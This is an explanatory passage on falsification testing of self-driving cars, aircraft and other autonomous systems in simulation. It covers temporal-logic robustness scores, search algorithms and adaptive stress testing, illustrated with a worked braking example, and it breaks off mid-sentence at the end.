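# Falsification of autonomous systems in photorealistic simulation, and the rare failures it misses

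## What falsification is and how it differs from proof and risk estimation

Falsification is a method for testing autonomous systems such as self-driving cars, drones and robots. The tester states a safety requirement, simulates the system many times under varying conditions, and searches for a run in which the system breaks the requirement. Road testing alone is not enough because staging dangerous encounters puts people at risk, whereas a simulated collision uses only computing time. Mathematically proving safety is still infeasible for most complete driving or flying systems. Engineers have used falsification and closely related methods on aircraft collision avoidance, ship navigation and commercial trucks.

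Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, sorted the aims of such testing into three tasks, a division that later authors have kept. A tester may want any failure at all, which is falsification proper, or the most likely failure, or the probability that a failure occurs. Formal verification, the attempt to prove that no failure exists, is a separate undertaking with other tools. ("Cyber-physical systems" are systems in which software and machinery interact over time, as in a car or an aircraft.)

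### A car, a van and a pedestrian

A small example helps to fix the vocabulary. A car drives at 10 m/s (36 km/h) past a parked van. A pedestrian steps out from behind the van, 15 m ahead of the car, and stops in the lane. The car's software needs a moment to detect the pedestrian, and then the car brakes at a steady 6 m/s². During the delay the car covers 10 m per second, and braking to a stop takes another 10² / (2 × 6) = 8.33 m. In metres, then:

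stopping distance = 10 × delay + 8.33

The delay is 0.5 s in ordinary conditions. It grows to 0.6 s if the sun is low or the pedestrian wears dark clothing, and to 0.9 s if both are true. These numbers are invented.

| Low sun | Dark clothing | Delay | Stopping distance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.5 s | 13.33 m | stops 1.67 m short |
| yes | no | 0.6 s | 14.33 m | stops 0.67 m short |
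| no | yes | 0.6 s | 14.33 m | stops 0.67 m short |
| yes | yes | 0.9 s | 17.33 m | hits the pedestrian |

In the last row, the car has 6 m left when it starts to brake, and it is still moving at about 5.3 m/s when it reaches the pedestrian. Any delay above 0.67 s ends in a collision.

The *system under test* is the complete driving software, from the processing of camera images to the braking command. The *environment* is everything the software has to deal with, including the road, the van, the pedestrian and the light. A *disturbance* is anything the tester may vary to provoke a failure, and the *scenario space* is the set of all disturbance values the tester allows. Here it has four points. Most tests allow far more, because a disturbance can change from moment to moment. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues,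 2026) tests the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck while another vehicle cuts into its lane. The test adds an error to the other vehicle's perceived position at every time step, so a single disturbance is a list of errors. Finding a damaging sequence is much harder than finding one damaging value, according to Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation*.

A *rollout*, or simulated run, is one complete simulation in which the system acts and the simulated world responds. It is *closed-loop* because the system's actions affect what it senses next. When a car brakes, for example, this changes how near a pedestrian is in the next camera image, which affects what the car does next. In open-loop testing, the software responds to recorded data, but its responses don't change that data. If a car brakes too late in a replay, it still receives the images from the original drive,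 in which somebody braked in time, so no collision can follow. Some tests of single components have no loop. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) gave a neural network one simulated image of a runway at a time and recorded whether it detected the runway.

The *specification* is a precise statement of what must always, or eventually, hold during a run. For the car, the distance to the pedestrian must always be above zero. Corso and colleagues give an aviation example: two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. They distinguish such safety properties, under which a bad event never happens, from liveness properties, under which a good event eventually happens. A finite run can show that a safety property was violated, but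 not that a liveness property was, because the good event could still happen later. Adding a deadline solves this problem. If a car must reach its goal within 100 seconds, a 100-second run is enough to show that it failed.

A *counterexample* is a run that violates the specification, and the last row of the table is one.

Testers usually treat the system as a *black box*: they supply inputs and observe outputs without using knowledge of the internals. Sometimes they have to, because the system is too complex to reason about. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) describes how suppliers in shipping may also hide a component's workings to protect their intellectual property.

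### The three tasks

Write x for the disturbances of one run, from its first moment to its last, and f(x) for the run that results. Write ψ for the specification, understood as the set of all runs that satisfy it, so that f(x) ∉ ψ means that the run is a violation. Falsification is then the following problem:

find any x such that f(x) ∉ ψ

Falsification does not take probability into account. A search procedure usually uses *robustness*, a measure of how far a run stayed from violating the specification, as its guide. It can stop at the first violation, however unlikely the circumstances.

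The other two tasks need a model p(x) of how likely each x is. Experts can write this model down, or engineers can fit it to data. When it describes how often each situation occurs where the system will be used, it is the *operating distribution*. Most-likely failure analysis looks for the failing x with the highest p(x):

x* = arg max p(x) subject to f(x) ∉ ψ

Failure probability estimation computes

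P(fail) = E[1{f(x) ∉ ψ}], with x drawn from p

The term 1{…} equals 1 for a run that violates the specification and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over p. P(fail) is therefore the long-run share of runs that would fail if conditions occurred as often as they do in use.

With sun and clothing as the only disturbances, exactly one combination fails. Falsification and most-likely failure analysis therefore return the same failure, and P(fail) is the chance that low sun and dark clothing coincide in such an encounter. The two methods can differ once the tester also varies the distance at which the pedestrian steps out. At 12 m the car hits the pedestrian even in good light, because it needs 13.33 m to stop. A falsifier might return either collision, while most-likely failure analysis returns the more likely one. P(fail) includes the probability of both.

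These collisions also belong to different *failure modes*, meaning groups of failures that share a cause. One is caused by slow detection, and the other by driving too fast past parked vans, which a better camera would not fix. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) criticizes falsification methods because they tend to converge on a single failing run, such as the most extreme one, and leave the other failures undescribed. Moss and colleagues prefer to estimate the probability of failure, because doing so requires a whole collection of failures and therefore also yields a counterexample and the most likely failure. A single counterexample doesn't show how often similar failures will occur. When failures are rare, estimating their probability takes a lot of computation, so testers often use importance sampling, which draws dangerous situations more often than they occur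 and then corrects for this.

A failure probability is also only as meaningful as the distribution p used to compute it. Warner and colleagues modeled position errors with an assumed bell curve instead of measuring them on a real truck. The curve's spread grows with distance and is meant as an upper limit on the errors a sensor may make and still meet its requirement. At 50 m ahead, the standard deviation along the road is 2 m. This model is a sensible way to look for weaknesses without depending on one brand of sensor, but a failure probability computed with it would not be a collision rate on the highway.

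### Formal verification

Verification proves that f(x) ∈ ψ for every x in the scenario space, instead of searching for a bad run. Sitorus and colleagues write testing and verification as almost the same formula, except that testing covers a selected, finite set of parameters and inputs, while verification covers the full set. In the pedestrian example the two coincide because only four runs are possible, so checking all four is a proof. Once the sun's height or the pedestrian's distance can take any value in a range, no list of runs is complete, and a proof has to cover whole ranges at once.

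A verifier does this for a neural network by computing bounds on the output that hold for every input in a set, such as all images that differ from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel. Layers that only multiply and add are easy to bound exactly. At the nonlinear units, the verifier uses straight-line bounds, which are safe but loose. If the final bounds satisfy the requirement, the requirement holds for every input in the set. If they do not, the verifier splits the set, or treats a unit's on and off states as separate cases, and repeats the process on each part. The number of parts can grow so large that the verifier runs out of time before it finishes.

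Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the results of the annual competition for neural network verification tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The best tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. The benchmark networks had up to 138 million parameters, so size alone no longer rules out verification. But many of the problems concern tiny changes to the input. One set, built for indoor robots, covers camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre. Proofs like these cover one network's output for inputs close to one image, and the organisers still call neural network verification an open problem.

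A driving requirement covers a whole run, so to prove it the verifier must bound the network's output, then the vehicle's motion, then the network's output at the next step, and so on. The looseness in these bounds builds up from step to step. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, call scalability "the central obstacle" to such proofs. Their tool certified six of the eight benchmark requirements that hold. The largest controller among the six had 500 hidden units, the one for adaptive cruise control had five layers of 20 units, and all of them worked from exact positions and speeds instead of images.

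Proof is harder still when the system relies on a camera. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) studied a case similar to the car and the pedestrian. They tried to prove that a vehicle with a front camera stops short of a stationary obstacle, using images of 32 × 32 pixels and dividing the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. With greyscale images, their procedure settled every cell in 1,043 hours on a high-end graphics processor, finding 6,536 safe and 3,464 with a failure. With colour images and a small perception network, it settled just over 80 per cent in 550 hours. Larger perception networks slowed it sharply. In about ten hours, it verified 120 cells with a network of 98,000 parameters and 10 cells with one of 1.73 million.

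No formula describes what a camera will record, so the researchers replaced the camera with a small learned image generator, and their proof covers only the vehicle fitted with that generator. They acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee linking the generator to the camera. Even so, the proof is stronger than anything testing could have shown about the same model, though it relied on testing too. The procedure first ran simulations that took little compute and found most of the failures, then attempted proofs only for the cells where no run had failed.

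### Why safe runs do not add up to a proof

The specification must hold for every run, so a single violating run shows that the system fails it, at least inside the simulator. Anyone with the simulator can replay that run. Ladner and colleagues describe a competition rule based on the same logic. When two tools disagree, the organisers run the alleged counterexample through the network themselves and accept the claimed violation if, and only if, the counterexample is valid.

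A collision in simulation may not happen on a real road, and a violation is not always the software's fault. In the example, a pedestrian who steps out 8 m ahead gets hit whatever the software does, because braking alone takes 8.33 m. Of nine collisions that one of their methods found, Warner and colleagues judged four unavoidable, because preventing them would have required harder braking than the truck could manage, and attributed the other five to the planner.

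Safe runs cannot prove that a system is always safe. Three of the four rows in the table end well, but they don't rule out a failure in the fourth. The truck tests show the same thing at full scale. In 2,000 runs with randomly drawn errors, about 26 hours of simulation, the truck never collided. Two guided search methods, each after 1,000 training runs, then found collisions within 300 runs, one in 94.6 per cent of its runs and the other in 3.1 per cent. The 2,000 clean runs were good evidence that collisions are rare under the assumed errors, but no evidence that they are impossible.

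Safe runs can amount to a proof if the tester also knows a limit on how much the outcome can change between neighbouring conditions. *Sampling-based Falsification and Verification* describes one way to do this. The tester enlarges the set of unsafe states by a margin, then simulates runs spread thoroughly enough that every possible run lies close to a simulated one. If all the simulated runs stay clear of the enlarged set, every other run stays clear of the original one. For the braking car, the limit would have to allow for the jump in delay from 0.6 s to 0.9 s, which a tester who has seen only the three safe rows has no reason to suspect. Without such a limit, more safe runs increase confidence, and *coverage* measures how thoroughly they fill the scenario space, but a counterexample may remain in the part they left out.

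### The argument that a search can miss failures

In the example as it stands, four runs exhaust the scenario space and no failure can hide. Test campaigns for real systems are in a different position. Moss and colleagues name costly simulators, inputs with many dimensions and the rarity of failures as the standing difficulties of the field. With one more premise, about how a search finds its way, they make up an argument:

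1. Simulated runs are expensive, so a tester can afford only a limited number.
2. The scenario space is vast compared with that number.
3. Some failures fill only a tiny part of the space.
4. The search gets little guidance towards those failures from the runs it has already made.

If all four premises hold, a finite search can end without a counterexample even though one exists.

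## How a run is scored by its distance from failure

The fourth premise holds when a run returns only pass or fail. In the pedestrian example, three of the four combinations of sun and clothing pass. A tester who records only the verdicts cannot tell that low sun or dark clothing brought the car a metre closer to the pedestrian, and can only guess where to look next. Guessing takes little time with four combinations, but Corso and colleagues call random search inefficient or even intractable where failures are rare.

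Testers replace the pass-or-fail verdict with a number that gets smaller as a run becomes more dangerous and drops below a threshold exactly when the run violates the specification. They then search for the run with the lowest number. For a plain collision, the number can be the miss distance, which is the closest approach between two road users or aircraft. For a requirement with several conditions or a deadline, testers usually write the requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, and compute the number from the formula.

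### Signal temporal logic

*Signal temporal logic* (STL), the temporal logic that falsification tools use most, describes quantities that change over time, such as a distance or a speed. Its building block is a comparison, such as gap > 0, and the robustness of a comparison is its margin. Operators join comparisons into longer requirements, and each operator has its own rule for combining scores.

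| Operator | Meaning | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| signal > c | the signal exceeds c | signal − c |
| not A | A is false | the score of A with its sign changed |
| A and B | both hold | the smaller of the two scores |
| A or B | at least one holds | the larger of the two scores |
| always A | A holds at every moment of a time window | the minimum of A's score over the window |
| eventually A | A holds at some moment of the window | the maximum of A's score over the window |
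| A until B | B comes true within the window, and A holds up to then | for each moment, the smaller of B's score then and A's lowest score before it; of these, the largest |

"Whenever A, then B" needs no rule of its own, because it means the same as "(not A) or B".

*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives the example of a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds. One run peaks at 119.6 within that window and scores about +0.4. The car passes 120 later, but this doesn't affect its score. Another run reaches 120.2 within the window and scores about −0.2, so it is a counterexample.

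The aircraft rule from the previous section, never closer than 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at once, combines "not", "and" and "always". Applying the scoring rules for these operators in turn gives the minimum over time of max(horizontal − 500, vertical − 100). Two aircraft whose closest moment is 400 feet apart horizontally and 60 feet vertically score max(−100, −40) = −40, and 40 feet more height between them would have brought the pair back to the limit. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2024) similarly describes robustness as a measure of how far one can disturb a run before it breaks the specification. A positive score guarantees that the run satisfies the formula, a negative score guarantees that it does not, and a score of exactly zero is inconclusive.

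For the braking car the formula is "always gap > 0". The gap only shrinks as the car rolls forward, so its minimum is the gap when the car stops, which is 15 m minus the stopping distance. The run in ordinary conditions scores +1.67 m, the runs with only low sun or only dark clothing each score +0.67 m, and the run that combines low sun and dark clothing scores −2.33 m.

The last figure depends on the simulator letting the car drive on through the pedestrian's position and counting the gap beyond it as negative. A simulator that stopped at the moment of contact would give every collision a score of 0.

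A search can use these scores to work in steps. It starts in ordinary conditions, then lowers the sun, and the score drops by a metre. It keeps the sun low, adds dark clothing, and produces a collision in the third run. Adding the two separate effects would predict a score of −0.33 m, which understates how bad the combination is, but the separate effects still lead the search toward the collision.

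### When one signal hides another

Suppose the tester adds a comfort rule that the car must never brake harder than 0.8 g (7.85 m/s²). If the car brakes at 6 m/s² in every run, its margin is 1.85 m/s², or 0.19 g. Joining the two rules with "and" means taking the smaller of their scores, so the result depends on the unit used for braking.

| Conditions | Gap score (m) | Combined, braking in m/s² | Combined, braking in g |
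|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | +1.67 | +1.67 | +0.19 |
| low sun or dark clothing | +0.67 | +0.67 | +0.19 |
| both | −2.33 | −2.33 | −2.33 |

The last two columns have the same car and the same two rules, but in the last column the score does not change until the collision happens, so it again gives the search no guidance.

Under "or" the larger score counts, so the signal with the larger values hides the other. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, give the example of a car that must be going faster than 20 whenever its engine turns at more than 4,000 revolutions per minute (rpm). At each moment the score is max(4000 − rpm, speed − 20). At 3,000 rpm and a speed of 25, the score is max(1000, 5) = 1000, and it stays at 1000 if the car slows to 21. Measuring engine speed in revolutions per hour would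 make the problem worse. According to Zhang and colleagues, most industrial requirements have this form, in which a trigger must be followed by a countermeasure.

An obvious remedy is to divide each signal by a typical value. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for every comparison, and the score keeps its sign because the divisor is positive. Dividing the gap by 15 m and the braking margin by 0.8 g changes the gaps in the first two rows of the table to 0.11 and 0.04. Both are below the braking margin of 0.24, so the score guides the search again. Corso and colleagues object that a tester may not know the range of a signal in advance.

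Rescaling can also do harm, as Zhang and colleagues showed in an experiment with a simulated car that had to stay below a speed of 135 and below 4,780 rpm. They multiplied the speed signal and its limit by the same factor, which leaves the requirement unchanged, and ran Breach, a standard falsification tool, 30 times at each setting.

| Factor on speed | Breach, successes in 30 | Bandit method, successes in 30 |
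|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 29 | 28 |
| 1 | 10 | 30 |
| 10 | 0 | 27 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 29 |

Multiplying speed by 10 brings it into the thousands, like the engine signal, as a tester would do to make the two comparable. Breach then never found a violation, because its search focused on pushing the engine past 4,780 rpm, which no input could do, rather than on breaking the speed limit, which was possible.

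The bandit method keeps the two scores separate. It is named after the problem of a gambler who must learn which of several slot machines pays while playing them. Here the machines are the two requirements. In each round the method picks one and searches for inputs that lower that requirement's score. The reward is the fraction by which the score has fallen from its highest value so far, so it does not depend on the score's unit. A bonus for the requirement with fewer attempts keeps the method from abandoning either too early. When "or" joins the requirements, both must be broken, so the method scores each only over the moments at which the other is already broken.

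The bandit method helps most where masking was the problem. On the hardest version of a fuel-control benchmark, with the original units, it succeeded 5 times in 30, compared with 6 for Breach. It also handles only requirements with two parts, while a realistic driving rule may have a dozen.

### Kinks and flat stretches

The minimum over time depends only on the worst moment, so changes at other moments have no effect on the score unless one of them becomes the worst. The score can have a kink where a small change in the disturbances makes a different moment the worst. A search that only compares scores can still work despite this, up to a point. Elimelech and colleagues note that methods that fit a smooth model to the scores can lose much of their performance on composite requirements. They propose a search that needs only a test of whether a run has failed.

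A search that follows the slope of the score has to have one everywhere, so it needs a smoothed version. A common replacement for the minimum of the values v₁, v₂, … is

smooth minimum = −ζ × log(e^(−v₁/ζ) + e^(−v₂/ζ) + …)

where a smaller ζ brings the result closer to the true minimum. *GradSTL* (2025) contains a machine-checked proof that its own smoothed operators converge to the exact ones in this way. *STLCG++* (2025) describes the usual practice of starting with a soft version and sharpening it towards the end of the optimisation.

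The smoothed score is always at or below the true minimum. If a car stops 0.67 m short, ζ is 0.1 m and the simulator records the standing car ten times, the smoothed score is 0.67 − 0.1 × log 10 = 0.44 m. If it records the car a thousand times, the score is −0.02 m, which falsely indicates a violation.

Zeng and colleagues want the smoothed score to err low because they use it to produce runs that must satisfy a formula. If the smoothed score is zero or more, the exact check is guaranteed to accept the run. Falsification looks for violations, and a negative smoothed score does not guarantee one, so a tester has to recompute the exact score before reporting a counterexample. When the time window is long, the slope of the smoothed score may also place almost no weight on the moments that cause the violation. The smoothing in *SparseMax-dSTL* (2026) stays below the exact score and keeps a minimum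 weight on those moments however long the window is.

Smoothing does not help where the score is flat. Suppose the tester varies the height of the sun, and glare sets in only below ten degrees. The score stays at +1.67 m from noon down to that point, so the tester cannot learn from it that a low sun matters. Yes-or-no requirements always give flat scores. For example, the requirement "Once the software has detected the pedestrian, it does not lose her" has only two possible scores, so a run in which the software almost lost her scores the same as any other success.

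One option is to learn a better score from data. Corso and colleagues report that researchers have proposed neural networks and other trained classifiers as scores for control systems that fail to settle. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) uses predicted collisions to decide where to concentrate driving tests. A learned score is only a guide, and the exact formula is still needed to determine whether a run failed.

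Another approach is to give the search more information than the robustness score. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues had a large language model propose the inputs, and gave it the signal names, the outputs of earlier runs, their robustness scores and the moment that determined each score. On 14 of 21 competition requirements, it needed fewer simulations on average to find a counterexample than the established tools. On six, it typically succeeded in the first simulation, before any score existed. A language model can predict without a score that full throttle will break a speed limit, but this advantage is probably smaller for disturbances less familiar than throttle and brake.

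### Collisions no driver could avoid

If the tester lets the search choose where the pedestrian steps out, it can minimise the gap score by placing the pedestrian very close to the car. At 1 m ahead of the car the score is 1 − 13.33 = −12.33 m, far lower than that of the collision in low sun. Every step-out closer than 13.33 m ends in a collision even in good light, so engineers learn little about their software from these runs. According to slides from Toyota Research Institute of North America, "never crash" is not a sufficient requirement, and the tester has to formalise the "unless".

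Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, wrote the "unless" condition in STL. They trained a simulated vehicle to provoke collisions on a two-lane highway and rewarded it only for valid ones. They discarded a collision as invalid if that vehicle had cut in or braked at less than a safe distance, or had accelerated into the tested car from behind. Adding a search over starting positions and speeds then produced 60 to 70 per cent more valid failures than the trained vehicle alone. Their safe distance for a car at 10 m/s behind a stationary one is 17 m, made up of 10 m for braking, 2 m for a 0.2 s reaction time and a 5 m reserve. They made the rule for vehicles, but applying it to the pedestrian at 15 m would exclude the one collision in the original example.

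Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, replayed each collision with a reference driver in place of the tested software. They used the "careful and competent driver" of UN Regulation 157, which governs automated lane keeping. If the reference driver avoids the collision, the failure counts against the software. Of the collisions that three existing generators produced, 7.3, 21.1 and 44.8 per cent counted against the software. For their own generator, which they built for this purpose, the figure was 88.7 per cent. With two other reference models, the figures for the same collisions were 79.7 and 97.1 per cent. All three reference models cover only speed and braking, and the study includes vehicles but not pedestrians.

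Zeng and colleagues check whether the tested car had any way to escape. They assume it keeps to its original course until the danger has been visible for 0.6 s, then look for a drivable path that avoids contact and stays on the road. Because they compute this path using the other vehicle's future motion, they also check whether a fixed braking response, which doesn't use that information, would have been enough.

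All these filters rest on an assumed reaction time. A reference driver who reacts in 0.5 s stops for the pedestrian at 15 m, but one who reacts in 0.7 s needs 15.33 m and hits her, so the same run counts as a software failure under the first assumption and as an unavoidable collision under the second. The share of avoidable collisions also depends on which controller drives the car. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) reports that, with the same test generator, 39.8 per cent of collisions were avoidable when the built-in autopilot of the driving simulator CARLA controlled the car and 84.1 per cent when a learned controller did.

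A run is just as uninformative if the car can pass the test without reacting, for example when a pedestrian crosses 100 m ahead and is gone before the car arrives. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) recommends test cases in which the car will fail unless it changes its speed.

### Who writes the specification

In 2025 and 2026 STL was still the common base for driving specifications, and researchers worked mainly on making formulas easier to write correctly. Zeng and colleagues had a language model draft the formula from a description in plain English. Each clause specifies which road user's movement it may change and which road users it may only observe, and a clause about the tested car may refer to the attacking vehicle only after the attack has become visible. An automatic checker returns errors to the language model and rejects the draft if three rounds of repair do not fix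 it. This method produced at least one valid scenario for 11 of the 16 types of pre-crash situation that public driving data can express. The numbers in the formulas are still a matter of judgement. The researchers set most of them during development, including the 3.5 m/s² threshold for hard braking, and did not test other values.

*STADA* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) starts from a requirement written in a related logic for finite runs. It generates every distinct opening scene that the requirement allows, then a varied set of continuations, to avoid relying on hand-made or random scenarios, which can miss behaviour that the requirement covers. The logic can express the order of events but not seconds or metres, so unlike STL it cannot express a reaction time directly.

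Even a well-formed specification covers only the failures someone thought of. Suppose the car stops 1.67 m short of the pedestrian and a van runs into it from behind. The formula "always gap > 0" refers only to the pedestrian, so the run scores +1.67 m and passes. A search could simulate this crash a thousand times without reporting it, and the score would not steer it toward similar crashes. Adding a clause about traffic behind the car would make these runs count as failures.

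In testing, an *oracle* is whatever determines whether an outcome is correct. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), which deals with software in general, separates defects that a specification would have caught if someone had written the scenario down from those for which no specification provides an oracle. The problem is worse in falsification because, as *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) observes, people design the formulas by hand and often restrict them to safety. Practitioners at nine firms, interviewed by Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) for *In the Driver's Seat*, listed comfort and human interventions alongside collisions among the measures they use to judge their vehicles. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² for a drifting plastic bag does badly on comfort but passes every formula in this section, including the 0.8 g limit.

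## How the search chooses the next simulated run

A search algorithm chooses the next run based on how the earlier runs scored. Corso and colleagues distinguish three families of algorithm for finding failures: optimisation, path planning and reinforcement learning. An optimiser fixes all the disturbances of a run in advance and receives only the final score. A planner builds runs piece by piece and branches off at promising moments. Reinforcement learning trains an adversary that picks each disturbance during the run. Algorithms that use more of what happens during a run generally need more access to the simulator.

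### Optimising whole runs

*Simulated annealing* is a random walk through the scenario space. The tester simulates a run, changes its disturbances slightly at random and simulates the result. A counterexample ends the search, and a run with a lower score becomes the new starting point. A run with a higher score may still become the starting point, with probability

exp(−β × rise in score)

where the tester usually increases β as the search goes on. Suppose the walk has reached the run with low sun and light clothing, which scores +0.67 m, and a random change lifts the sun again, for a score of +1.67 m. With β = 2 per metre the walk accepts this step 14 per cent of the time, and with β = 10 about once in 22,000 times. The early detours help it leave dead ends, meaning runs from which every small change raises the score although a collision exists elsewhere.

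*CMA-ES* (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws a batch of runs from a bell-shaped distribution over the disturbances, ranks them by score, shifts and stretches the distribution towards the best ones, and repeats. The stretching captures disturbances that act together, such as low sun and dark clothing. A genetic algorithm also works in batches, but makes new runs by mixing the disturbances of two good runs or altering one at random.

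These methods need only one score per run, so they work with almost any simulator. But they have to set every disturbance in the run at once, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the length of the run. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) tested a car approaching a crosswalk, with six disturbance values at each of up to 50 time steps. An optimiser that set them all at once would have to choose up to 300 numbers per run.

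*Bayesian optimisation* does more computing between runs, which is worthwhile when each run itself takes a lot of computing. It fits a statistical model that predicts the scores of unsimulated runs and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. It then simulates the most promising run, updates the model and repeats.

To follow it on the example, keep the pedestrian in dark clothing and the sun low, and vary only the sun's direction, in steps of 10° from 60° left of the road ahead (−60°) to 60° right. Suppose glare is worst at 42° to the right, and that the detection delay depends on the distance d, in degrees, from that direction:

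delay = 0.6 + 0.3 / (1 + (d/5)²)

The delay is then 0.9 s in the worst direction and close to 0.6 s in directions far from it, as in the original table. Only 2 of the 13 directions, 40° and 50°, lead to a collision.

The model can be a very simple *Gaussian process*, the usual kind of model for this purpose. Between two directions already simulated, the predicted score lies on the straight line between their scores. The uncertainty, in metres, is 0.1 × √(u × v / (u + v)), where u and v are the distances in degrees to those two directions. The search next simulates the direction where the prediction minus twice the uncertainty is lowest.

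| Run | Sun's direction | Predicted score | Uncertainty | Prediction − 2 × uncertainty | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −60° | – | – | – | +0.66 m |
| 2 | +60° | – | – | – | +0.45 m |
| 3 | +10° | 0.54 | 0.54 | −0.54 | +0.60 m |
| 4 | −20° | 0.62 | 0.41 | −0.21 | +0.65 m |
| 5 | +40° | 0.51 | 0.35 | −0.18 | −1.92 m |

Run 3 is near the middle because that is far from both starting points. Run 4 is on the left, where the widest gap remains, even though the predicted scores are lower on the right. Once run 4 has narrowed that gap, the search tries 40° in run 5, because the gap there is still wide and the scores are falling on that side. The model predicted a safe stop at 40°, but the car hits the pedestrian.

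Picking directions at random without repeats would have taken 4.7 runs on average, so the model saves no runs on a problem this small. Gaussian processes also work poorly on large problems, with many disturbances and many past runs. Corso and colleagues describe one remedy, which keeps a coarse model of the whole space and fits finer models to promising regions, leaving a region when it stops yielding lower scores. Elimelech and colleagues add that the standard methods assume a fixed number of disturbances, each varying over a continuous range, which doesn't fit a variable such as the number of parked vans in a street.

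### Growing a run from its promising moments

An optimiser that has found a near miss starts the next run from the beginning. A *rapidly exploring random tree* (RRT), an algorithm from robot motion planning, reuses the part of the run that led there. It stores the states that simulated runs have passed through, such as the car's position and speed and the pedestrian's position, and links them into a tree whose root is the starting state. Suppose the tester can make the pedestrian hurry, stop or turn back every half second. The algorithm repeats four steps:

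1. It draws a random target state, for example the car 5 m from the pedestrian at full speed.
2. It finds the state in the tree that is closest to the target.
3. From that state it looks for a disturbance that moves the run towards the target, and simulates it for half a second.
4. It adds the resulting state to the tree as a new branch and checks whether the branch violates the specification.

Branching from partway through a run saves computing time only if the simulator can save and restore its state. A half-second branch that starts eight seconds into a run then takes half a second of simulation. Otherwise the simulator has to replay the disturbances from the root, which takes 8.5 s in total and works only if the same disturbances always produce the same run. The saved state also has to include whatever the driving software keeps in memory, such as the tracks of other road users.

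To find the closest state, the tester has to define distance, and the search depends heavily on that definition. If one stored state differs from the target by 2 m and another by 2 m/s, the tester has to decide which is closer. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that there is no obvious measure when a state has many variables of different types and scales.

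Trees also stop growing when most random targets are unreachable. If the targets include pedestrians running at 60 km/h, the algorithm keeps selecting the state with the fastest pedestrian and gets no further. To avoid this, researchers have penalised states that repeatedly fail to produce anything new. Another variant starts from a collision and grows the tree backwards in time. According to Corso and colleagues, it did better at finding rare failures of an adaptive cruise control system, but it needed more computing and a simulator that can start from any observed state.

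Elimelech and colleagues also note that these planners suit safety properties rather than liveness properties, such as reaching a destination. A liveness property is unmet on every branch from the start, so the planner has nothing to check in an unfinished run.

*Las Vegas tree search* also builds runs in pieces, but it starts with long, extreme disturbances, such as full throttle for many seconds, because these are more likely to cause a violation. If these cause none, it tries shorter, milder ones. After each piece, it computes the lowest and highest robustness the finished run could still have, and abandons the run if even the lowest is safe.

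### Adaptive stress testing

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest total reward. In *adaptive stress testing*, the method of Lee and colleagues, the actions are disturbances and the program plays against the system under test. The goal is the most likely failure, so the reward has to favour failures and also favour ordinary circumstances:

- at each step during the run, the logarithm of the probability of the chosen disturbance;
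- at the end of a run with a failure, a fixed bonus of zero or more;
- at the end of a run without a failure, minus the miss distance.

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the most likely failing run has the highest total. The terms are hard to balance. Suppose the sun is low in 10 per cent of encounters with a pedestrian, the pedestrian's clothing is dark in 30 per cent, the two are independent, and the bonus is zero. The middle column below gives each run's total reward. The last column uses the penalties that Koren and Kochenderfer chose for runs without a collision, 100,000 plus 10,000 times the remaining distance.

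| Conditions | Outcome | Reward with plain miss distance | Reward with large penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | stops 1.67 m short | −2.13 | −116,667 |
| low sun | stops 0.67 m short | −3.33 | −106,669 |
| dark clothing | stops 0.67 m short | −1.98 | −106,668 |
| both | collision | −3.51 | −3.51 |

With the plain miss distance, the collision ranks last because it is the least likely of the four runs, so the program would learn to avoid it. With the large penalties, the collision ranks first and the near misses still rank above the uneventful run. Lee and colleagues state that, in general, the gap between the failure bonus and the penalty must be large enough that the program first looks for a failure and only then for a more likely one.

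Lee and colleagues applied the method to the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), which advises pilots on how to avoid nearby aircraft and succeeds the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). The US Federal Aviation Administration gave them prototypes as compiled software. They could not read or set the software's internal memory, so a planner could not have saved and restored its state.

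A simulator's random events, such as sensor errors and pilot reactions, come from a random number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. The search therefore chooses a seed for each time step instead of choosing the wind or the pilot's delay directly. To return to an earlier moment, it resets the simulator and replays the seeds that led there. The simulator only has to allow resets, accept seeds, and output the probability of each step, whether a failure occurred, and the miss distance.

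*Monte Carlo tree search* picks the seeds. Each moment in its tree has several seeds that the search has already tried, and it usually follows the one with the highest value of

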